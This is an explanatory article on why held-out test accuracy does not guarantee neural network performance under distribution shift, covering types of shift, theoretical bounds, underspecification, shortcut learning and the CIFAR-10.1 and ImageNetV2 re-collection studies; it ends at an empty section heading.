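# Why held-out test accuracy does not guarantee performance under distribution shift, and how neural networks are tested for it

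## What a held-out test measures

Held-out accuracy is the usual measure of how well a machine learning model performs. Developers set aside part of their labelled data before training, run the trained model on it, and report the share of answers that match the labels. This figure is a sound estimate of how the model will perform on more data from the same source. In use, models also receive data from other sources, such as photographs from a different camera, street scenes in poor light, or familiar questions in new words. Distribution shift is any such difference between the test data and the data in use. Accuracy can fall sharply under distribution shift, even when a person would find the new inputs no harder.

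The problem is hard to handle in neural networks, the models behind most current image and language systems, because nobody can tell from a network's millions of numerical parameters what it will do with an unfamiliar input. Researchers have therefore adapted test methods from software engineering. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traces the earliest work in one large family of these methods to 2017. Much of this research is on classifiers, especially image classifiers. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list.

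### The split and the estimate

A developer with, say, 60,000 photographs of animals, each labeled with the animal's name, will usually divide them at random into three parts. The learning algorithm adjusts the model to fit the first part, the training set. The developer compares several versions of the model on the second, the validation set, and picks one. The developer doesn't use the third part, the test set, until the end.

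Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains the need for a held-out test with an extreme case. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. It makes no errors on its own training data, because each item is most similar to itself, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it will label new data. The validation score has a milder form of the same problem. The developer chose the version that scored best on the validation examples, so part of its score is luck.

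The test set avoids both faults if two assumptions hold. Its examples must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label, and future inputs must come from that same distribution. Test examples and future examples are then interchangeable, so the error rate on the test set equals, on average, the error rate on future inputs.

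Any single test set can still be a lucky or an unlucky sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how unlucky. For a model chosen without the help of the test set, and a test set of *n* examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$|\text{held-out accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

True accuracy is the expected accuracy over the whole distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a held-out bound for neural networks from the same inequality. With the trained network held fixed, its answer on each test example is independently right or wrong, like the flip of a biased coin, and estimating its true accuracy amounts to estimating the coin's bias.

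With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 40, or about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136, or about 1.4 points. A network that scores 92% therefore has a true accuracy between about 90.6% and 93.4%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many examples. The formula does not depend on the network's size or design, so held-out testing works well even for models whose reasoning no one understands.

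The bound requires a fresh test set. Seldin describes a developer who tests one model, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and adopts it because it does better on the same test set. The second score is biased because the test set was used to choose the model. When someone compares *M* models, all fixed in advance, the bound still holds with 2*M*/δ in place of 2/δ. This widens the margin only slightly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of *M*. CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that evaluate models on it. If each of 15,000 papers had contributed one model fixed in advance, the margin would still be only 2.6 points.

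Researchers look at the published scores before designing the next model, which the corrected formula does not cover. Seldin considers many popular public datasets heavily overfitted as a result. The Max Planck essay reports, however, that the ranking of models on one dataset largely carries over to others, although the accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. A drop in accuracy on a new test set may therefore come from overuse of the old one, a difference between the two distributions, or both.

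### What the interval leaves out

The margin of 1.4 points covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which examples end up in the test set. If the deployment distribution (the distribution of inputs the model meets in use) differs from the test distribution, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on the test distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. Both are in English, and people can read both, but the interval from a *Journal* test set does not apply to tweets. Theorists have derived bounds on error under shift, but these need further assumptions about how the two distributions relate.

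*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used students on a university campus as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. A held-out set from the same samples would have confirmed the near-perfect score, with a narrow confidence interval. Most of those differences would disappear among real patients, because the sick and the healthy would be of similar age. The chapter, written by people the startup had consulted, concludes that standard corrections were unlikely to fix the problem.

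Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, clarified terminology that had become inconsistent, with different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They write *x* for the input and *y* for the label, and define a shift as any difference in the joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) between training and use. They call the second stage "test", meaning the environment where the classifier will be used, not a held-out set. Most of the literature covers three kinds of shift, which differ in which part of the joint distribution changes.

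In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), changes, while *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in the class frequencies, *P*(*y*), while the distribution of inputs within each class, *P*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. For example, a disease may become more or less common without any change in its symptoms. Such a shift can change a classifier's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class is constant. A classifier that recognises 95% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones scores 87.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 81.5% in a clinic where one patient in ten is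 sick.

Concept shift changes the relation between input and label. In the simplest case, *P*(*x*) stays the same and *P*(*y* | *x*) changes. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same picture of a bottle is "soda" in one state and "pop" in another. Getting better at recognising bottles doesn't help a model choose between the two names.

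Moreno-Torres and colleagues also list the case in which the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels change together, but they set it aside as rarer and too hard to solve at the time. It may be more common than they suggest. A hospital that adopts another hospital's diagnostic model may have different scanners, patients and diagnostic criteria from the first day. Methods that generate tests by altering existing inputs mostly deal with covariate shift, because a tester can dim a photograph and still know what it shows.

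### Neurons, layers and ReLU

A network receives its input as an array of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for handwritten digits, is an array of 784 brightness values. The network passes these through a series of layers, each consisting of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

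$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases. Each neuron computes *z*, the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, then applies a simple function to *z* and sends the result, its activation, to the next layer. In the networks that testing researchers study, the most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias 0.1 computes *z* = 0.5 for the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, and passes on 0.5. For the inputs 0.2 and 0.5, it computes *z* = −1 and passes on 0.

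ReLU thus works like a switch. For any input, some neurons are on and the rest are off, and with that pattern fixed, everything between the input and the last layer is linear arithmetic. Several test methods count the neurons an input switches on, or search for an input that flips a chosen neuron. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

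### Valid inputs

This arithmetic does not check whether the input makes sense. Conventional programs can do so through preconditions, which are explicit conditions on what they accept. For example, a square-root function can stop with an error when it receives a negative number. A network accepts any array of the right shape. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car. It returns the name of an animal because it always selects the class with the highest score. Developers can put a filter in front of the network to reject such inputs.

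Most arrays of the right shape are meaningless as test inputs. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, and only a tiny fraction of them look like digits. A tester could get any number of answers from the network by feeding it random static, but would learn nothing from them because static has no correct label.

Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input as one that human experts in the domain can recognise and confidently label from the task's own list. Validity depends on the task, so a clear photograph of a car is valid for a vehicle classifier but not for an animal classifier. A valid input need not be realistic. If a digitally altered dog looks unlike any real animal but is still recognisable as a dog, it is valid, and a network that labels it a cat has made a real error. People may disagree about whether some inputs are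 valid, since two people can read a smudged 4 differently. Applying the definition also takes human time, so researchers have tried to automate the check.

### Test suites, seeds and oracles

A held-out set is a random sample used to estimate an error rate. Software testers more often use a test suite, a set of inputs they choose or generate to expose failures. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a count of wrong answers. A network that fails on 300 of the 1,000 images in a suite will not necessarily fail on 30% of its inputs in deployment, because the images were meant to cause failures. The suite shows that certain failures exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are in deployment.

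To build such a suite for a network, testers usually alter seeds, which are inputs whose correct label they already know. They do this partly to get around what software engineers call the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that research on generating test inputs had advanced much further than research on checking outputs. A formal specification can serve as the oracle where one exists. Otherwise, the last resort is for a person to judge each output.

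Held-out testing uses existing labels as the oracle, which determines whether each output is correct. A newly generated image has no label, and developers cannot write a specification to replace it. They train a network to recognise cats because they cannot write down rules for what a cat looks like.

Metamorphic testing checks a program's outputs against each other, so the tester does not need to know the correct output for each input. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reposting of the paper that introduced the method some two decades earlier, proposes building each new test from one that the program has apparently passed. The new test relies on a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example of the sine function, for which sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). A tester who does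 not know the sine of 1 can run the program on 1 and on 2.1416 (π − 1, rounded). If the answers differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

For an image classifier, a typical relation is that dimming a photograph slightly does not change its label. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the original photograph the source input and the dimmed one the follow-up input. When the source is a seed, its known label also applies to the follow-up, so the tester can mark the network's answer right or wrong without anyone labelling the dimmed copy. Testers can also use the relation on unlabelled photographs, which are cheap and plentiful, because if the network classifies the original as a fox and the dimmed copy as a dog, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the animal is.

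The relation is only a partial oracle. A network that calls a fox a dog in both versions satisfies it, just as a broken sine program that always returns zero satisfies sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). Unlike the sine relation, which is a theorem, a relation about photographs is a person's judgement about the task, and it holds only within limits. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a small rotation, but half a turn makes it a 9. A photograph of a fox dimmed by a tenth still shows a fox, but one dimmed almost to black may show nothing a person could name, in which case it has no correct label.

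## Why the result does not carry over to a shifted distribution

Held-out accuracy is an average over the test distribution, so rare kinds of input have little effect on it. If dim photographs are rare in that distribution, a network that fails on them can have the same held-out accuracy as one that handles them well. If they become common in deployment, the first network's errors on them will lower its accuracy much more.

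### The same errors with new weights

Suppose the inputs fall into kinds, such as street photographs taken in daylight and at dusk. Let $p_k$ be the share of kind *k* in the test distribution, $q_k$ its share in the deployment distribution, and $e_k$ the model's error rate on that kind. The two overall error rates are

$$\text{err}_P = \sum_k p_k e_k \qquad \text{err}_Q = \sum_k q_k e_k$$

Both sums contain the same $e_k$ and differ only in their weights, provided that dusk photographs in deployment resemble those in the test distribution and keep the same labels.

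Two classifiers can have the same held-out error but different errors in deployment. Suppose model A misclassifies 1% of daylight photographs and 40% of dusk photographs, while model B misclassifies 1.39% of both. Dusk photographs make up 1% of the test distribution but 20% of the deployment distribution. A's held-out error is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%, the same as B's. In deployment, A's error rises to 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 8.8%, while B's stays at 1.39%.

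| | Held-out accuracy (1% dusk) | Deployment accuracy (20% dusk) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98.61% | 91.2% |
| Model B | 98.61% | 98.61% |

A larger test set would only confirm that A and B are tied, since Hoeffding's bound concerns accuracy on the test distribution. Scoring each kind of photograph separately would reveal the difference between them. About 100 of 10,000 test photographs show dusk, and A would fail on about 40 of those, compared with one or two for B. But the developer has to think of checking dusk and record which photographs show it.

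Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) describe the same difficulty for text in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They split a shift into observable and unobservable parts, and point out that established corrections deal only with the observable part. For example, a team that reweights its test reviews by length and topic does not correct for a difference in dialect that it never recorded. Their method uses an assumed strength of the omitted variables to calculate bounds on worst-case performance, so the bounds depend on how strong the developer assumes those variables are.

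### Two limits on the change

Even without knowing the $e_k$, a developer can bound how much the error rises by knowing how far the shares move. One measure of this movement is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. For a list of kinds, it equals half the sum of the absolute changes in share, which here is ½(0.19 + 0.19) = 0.19.

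"The model is wrong" is itself an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the total variation distance:

$$|\text{err}_Q - \text{err}_P| \le \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

A's error could therefore rise from 1.39% to at most 20.39%. It actually rises by 0.19 × (0.40 − 0.01), or 7.41 points.

The other limit uses the density ratio, $q_k/p_k$, which is how many times more common a kind is in deployment than in the test distribution. The ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20 for dusk and about 0.81 for daylight. If *r* is the largest ratio, each term of the deployment error satisfies $q_k e_k \le r\,p_k e_k$, and adding up the terms gives

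$$\text{err}_Q \le r \cdot \text{err}_P$$

For A, the density-ratio bound allows an error of up to 20 × 1.39%, or 27.8%, which is looser than the total variation bound. For models with less than 1% held-out error, the density-ratio bound is tighter. At 0.1% held-out error, it allows up to 2% error in deployment, while the total variation bound allows up to 19.1%. Neither bound can be tightened without further information, because a model that errs on every dusk photograph and on no daylight ones has 1% held-out error and 20% deployment error, the maximum under both bounds.

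Suppose the test distribution contains no dusk photographs. The ratio for dusk is then 0.20 divided by zero, so no finite *r* exists and the density-ratio bound does not apply. A would score 99% on held-out data, but its deployment error could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on its error on dusk photographs. The total variation bound still applies, with a distance of 0.20, and limits deployment error to 21%. The density-ratio bound works only if every kind of input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test distribution.

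Bad luck in sampling can have a similar effect. If dusk photographs make up 1% of the test distribution, a test set of 100 photographs will contain none about 37% of the time. A model that fails only at dusk would make no errors on such a test set. Multiplying its observed error by 20 still gives zero, although its true deployment error is 20%.

Both bounds also cover concept shift if they compare the joint distributions of input and label, but they are hard to use on raw images. A new camera may leave faint noise in every picture, invisible to people but enough for a computer to tell the new images from the old almost perfectly. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and the bound allows any error up to 100%. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) adds that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary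 distributions. Its version of the bound uses twice the total variation distance, or 0.38 in the example, plus a term for changes in the labelling rule. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states a related bound with the total variation distance itself.

### A bound that needs mostly unlabelled data

Ben-David and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that ignores differences no classifier in a chosen class could be affected by. They treat problems with two labels and speak of a source distribution, which supplies the labelled data, and a target distribution, where the model will be used. Let *H* be the class of classifiers under consideration, for example all settings of one network's weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *h* in *H* satisfies

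$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

On the left is the target error, the quantity the developer wants. The source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is what a held-out test estimates.

The divergence, $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$, compares how often two classifiers in *H* disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in *H*. Measuring it requires no labels, because disagreement depends only on the classifiers' predictions. In practice, researchers approximate this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more mistakes this classifier makes, the closer the two distributions are.

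The square root covers sampling error in the divergence, which the developer estimates from *m'* unlabelled inputs from each distribution. *d* is the VC dimension of *H*, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. Even with a VC dimension of 100 and 100,000 inputs from each distribution, this term is about 0.63 at 95% confidence. The bound shows what target error depends on, but large networks have far higher VC dimensions, so it is not useful for calculating that error.

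The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in *H* achieves, and *h\** is the classifier that achieves it. Whenever *h* errs on a target input, either *h\** errs too or the two disagree, so the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h\** plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. Wherever they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the two errors of *h\**, which sum to λ.

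Measuring λ requires labels from the target distribution, because one of its two terms is the error on that distribution. In the street example, λ is at most 2.78% if the class includes model B, which errs on 1.39% of photographs in both settings. But a developer would learn B's error in deployment only by labelling some deployment photographs. The usual assumption is that λ is small, on the grounds that people can label both sets by the same rules.

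Failure on a shifted distribution can be hard to notice. A popular family of methods trains a network to produce similar internal features for source (training) and target (shifted) inputs while keeping source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, constructs a counterexample in which both aims succeed and the network can still fail on the target. For example, a network trained to label photographs of cats and dogs could give cartoon dogs the features of photographed cats, and cartoon cats those of photographed dogs. The two sets of features would match perfectly, but the network would mislabel every cartoon.

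### What no learner can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no learning algorithm can in general avoid these terms by studying unlabelled target inputs. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They consider three assumptions: covariate shift (each input has the same label probabilities in the source and the target), a small divergence, and a small λ. Earlier work had shown that learning can succeed when the divergence and λ are both small. The new theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of these two assumptions.

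In both theorems, the source and target inputs can be arranged so that every learner, with any amount of data, fails on some labelling of the target inputs that satisfies the stated assumptions. On that labelling, the learner's target error is at least one half with probability at least one half. The theorem that does not assume a small divergence requires a class that contains an ordered family of classifiers, such as cut-off points on a line. The theorem that does not assume a small λ requires only that the VC dimension be much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

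The construction uses points on a line at multiples of a tiny step. The source consists of the odd multiples, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even multiples. The classifiers are thresholds, which assign label 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. No point belongs to both sets, so covariate shift holds whatever the labels of the even points are. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each set, so the divergence is close to zero. The even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner's data are identical in the two cases. Any classifier's target error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

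The same problem arises even when the goal is only to estimate a finished model's accuracy on the target. In this example, a model that always answers 0 has perfect held-out accuracy, but its accuracy on the target is either 100% or 0%. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data therefore need a further assumption.

Reweighting the labelled data to match the target is a natural remedy to try in a case such as model A's, but Ben-David and colleagues show that it can help or do harm, with little in the data to indicate which. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold classifier for the source data predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, with 10% source error. If the target labels are 1, this classifier is wrong on every target input, and reweighting towards inputs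 above 0.9 corrects all the errors. If the target labels are 0, the original classifier is right on every target input and the reweighted one is wrong on all of them. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, because the labels of inputs above 0.9 differ between source and target, but interleaving source and target points as before makes the assumption hold again.

Stronger assumptions help only partly. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, which are often easy to collect.

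These are worst cases, with target labels chosen to make the learner fail. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice. When it does, it must depend on some property of the task beyond covariate shift.

### Equal on held-out data, different under shift

Models A and B are invented, but real training procedures produce pairs like them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. Which model it returns depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed can determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

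This can happen without a neural network, as in an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, case counts grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two days. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the ten-day case and under 5% in the two-day case.

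D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same neural network many times, checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, and ran them on stress tests, which are evaluations aimed at a particular behaviour. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained network by varying the random choices in the last stage of training. One stress test digitally altered the standard test photographs, and another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

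| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds had nearly the same accuracy on standard photographs but differed by several points on pixelated ones. Their small differences in held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which would do better on the altered images. Still, all the copies lost about 56 points on pixelated images, and underspecification accounts only for the few points of variation around that average.

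D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their ranking on it had almost no relation to their ranking on a stress test (a rank correlation of 0.07). The stress test used pairs of sentences that shared many words but in which one did not follow from the other. Versions trained to rate how similar two sentences are also varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. The correlation between their ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

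The medical evidence is weaker. The performance of ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but sampling error would not easily explain the difference. For a skin-condition classifier, the variation across skin types was mostly no larger than chance would produce.

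These networks are now old, but newer work has found the same instability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning procedure for a language model with different random seeds. The scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on its 1,000-item benchmark. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated how such variation affects comparisons between medical imaging models. With a standard deviation of one point between runs, one model had to lead another by more than three points before the lead was convincing. They took the one-point figure from studies with only a few hundred images, and expect less variation on larger test sets.

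Two models with equal test accuracy can still disagree on individual items. If each is right on 60% of a test set, both may be right on as little as 20% of it, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two fine-tuned models with that overlap. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that language models differing only in their random seed come to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Rare words contribute little to an average score but may be much more common in other data.

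D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to the one trained copy of a model that was tested, not to the model's design or training method. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on their work by defining the smallest stress test needed to decide between two candidate models.

### Incidental cues

Models with the same held-out accuracy can perform differently on shifted data, partly because they can rely on different features. For example, cows often stand in grass, so a model can recognise many of them by the grass. Researchers call this shortcut learning. If the cue and the true feature predict the label equally well in the training data, a model that uses the cue can match the held-out score of one that uses the true feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan,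 Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that models can pick up such cues even in easy tasks that they could solve without them. It traces this to geometric and statistical imbalances that the cue creates in the data.

Sometimes the cue does improve accuracy on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have lowered test accuracy, but they would be missing if the classifier examined patients before a doctor did. D'Amour and colleagues class this as a structural failure, not underspecification, because every model that does best on the held-out data must use the ink.

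In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) created a cue of this sort that people can hardly see. They assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each ImageNet class, then trained networks on versions of the dataset in which images had their class's setting with varying probability and a random setting otherwise. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule. On the original test images, a weak link made no noticeable difference and a strong one reduced accuracy. A developer with only the matching test set would have seen the improvement but not the loss. Most of the links tested were far stronger than the one that occurs naturally in ImageNet, so the experiment shows how such a cue can affect accuracy, but not how large the effect is in ordinary use.

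Larger models do not reliably avoid such cues. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text descriptions. One test, UrbanCars, uses images of city and country vehicles pasted onto city and country backgrounds, with an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. The score is accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 85.0%, 83.1% and 83.0% scored 73.6%, 86.4% and 31.2% respectively on UrbanCars, where guessing would be expected to score 50%. Across all the models, size had a correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. Models trained on larger and better-filtered datasets did tend to score higher on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model relies on backgrounds,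 although the gap between these three models is not underspecification in D'Amour's sense, because they differ in design and training data.

Models with higher held-out accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This overall correlation can hide subsets of the shifted data where the opposite holds, even though some take it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) evaluated about 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training. Over all 71,433 images, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60, so models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on those images.

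An algorithm had searched for a subset of X-rays on which models with better overall performance did worse, and no hospital's patients would arrive selected in that way. However, the reversal also held for models that the search had not used, and it did not appear in random subsets. The X-ray subset also made some medical sense. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or disease of the lining around the lungs. A hospital that treats many such patients could end up with a worse model by choosing the one with the higher held-out accuracy. The size of the largest subset that shows a reversal varies greatly between datasets. In a collection where the shift was from photographs and paintings to sketches, it was only 250 of 3,929 images.

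## How far image classifiers fall on re-collected and shifted test sets

In theory, a classifier's accuracy could stay the same under a shift or collapse, so finding out requires new test data. The mildest test is to collect a new test set by the original procedure and run existing models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

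### Two test sets, collected again

The images in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images sorted under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword because the classes have unusual contents, such as an aeroplane class whose most common keyword is "stealth bomber". They kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover over 95% of the dataset. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers, looked through CIFAR-10's images for each keyword, and picked about 9,000 similar ones from Tiny Images that CIFAR-10 had not used. A second researcher removed any that were unclear or broke the original labelling instructions. The team then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates, including those of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier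 on the new set, CIFAR-10.1, until it was finished.

Re-collecting ImageNet took more work. Most papers report accuracy on its validation set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, so that set serves as the test set in practice. Nearly all of these photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team searched Flickr for the names of each class among photographs from the year or two after ImageNet's collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might use a model trained on ImageNet. The search gave 208,145 candidates.

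Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw grids of 48 images with a class definition and selected the images that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The grids also included some original validation images so that the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten new images with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. They checked all 10,000 by hand and replaced faulty ones over 33 rounds. The finished set, ImageNetV2, had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the original images, which suggests it was slightly easier, if anything.

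Every model did worse on the new test sets. The table shows the model that scored highest on each original test set and some weaker models, all from 2018 or earlier.

| Dataset | Model | Original set | New set | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
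| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places. A straight line describes the relation between old and new accuracy well, with both in per cent:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

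A CIFAR-10 model that was one point better than another on the old test set was about 1.7 points better on the new one.

### Overfitting or harder images

Sampling error on the new sets is about one point, far too little to explain most of these losses. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the old test sets or a slight difference between the old and new distributions.

Recht and colleagues consider overfitting an unlikely explanation for the drop, because later models gained more accuracy on the new test set than on the old one. If overfitting were the main cause, later models would have gained less on the new set, since each built on more rounds of tuning against the same old images. They concede that this argument does not exclude overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Ruling that out would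 take a second test set from the original collection, kept hidden for years, and they knew of none for either dataset.

They checked several other explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, but removing this advantage would lower a typical model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Retuning a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new set only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models misclassified most often in both sets, and the students' average accuracy was no lower on the new images.

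The team also trained networks to tell the old CIFAR-10 images from the new. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, barely above chance. By this measure the two distributions are almost the same, although VGG's accuracy was eight points lower on the new images. The networks were trained on only 3,200 images, so a larger training set might have revealed a difference.

From the same pool of candidates, the team built two more ImageNet test sets with higher selection frequencies, meaning that a larger share of workers agreed on each image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for ImageNetV2 (mean selection frequency 0.73), 3.2 points lower for a set with a mean of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher for a set with a mean of 0.93. All three contained correctly labelled photographs from Flickr. A seemingly minor choice about how many workers must agree on an image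 therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, which is about the gap between the best and worst networks in the study if the very oldest designs are excluded.

### A bias in the matching

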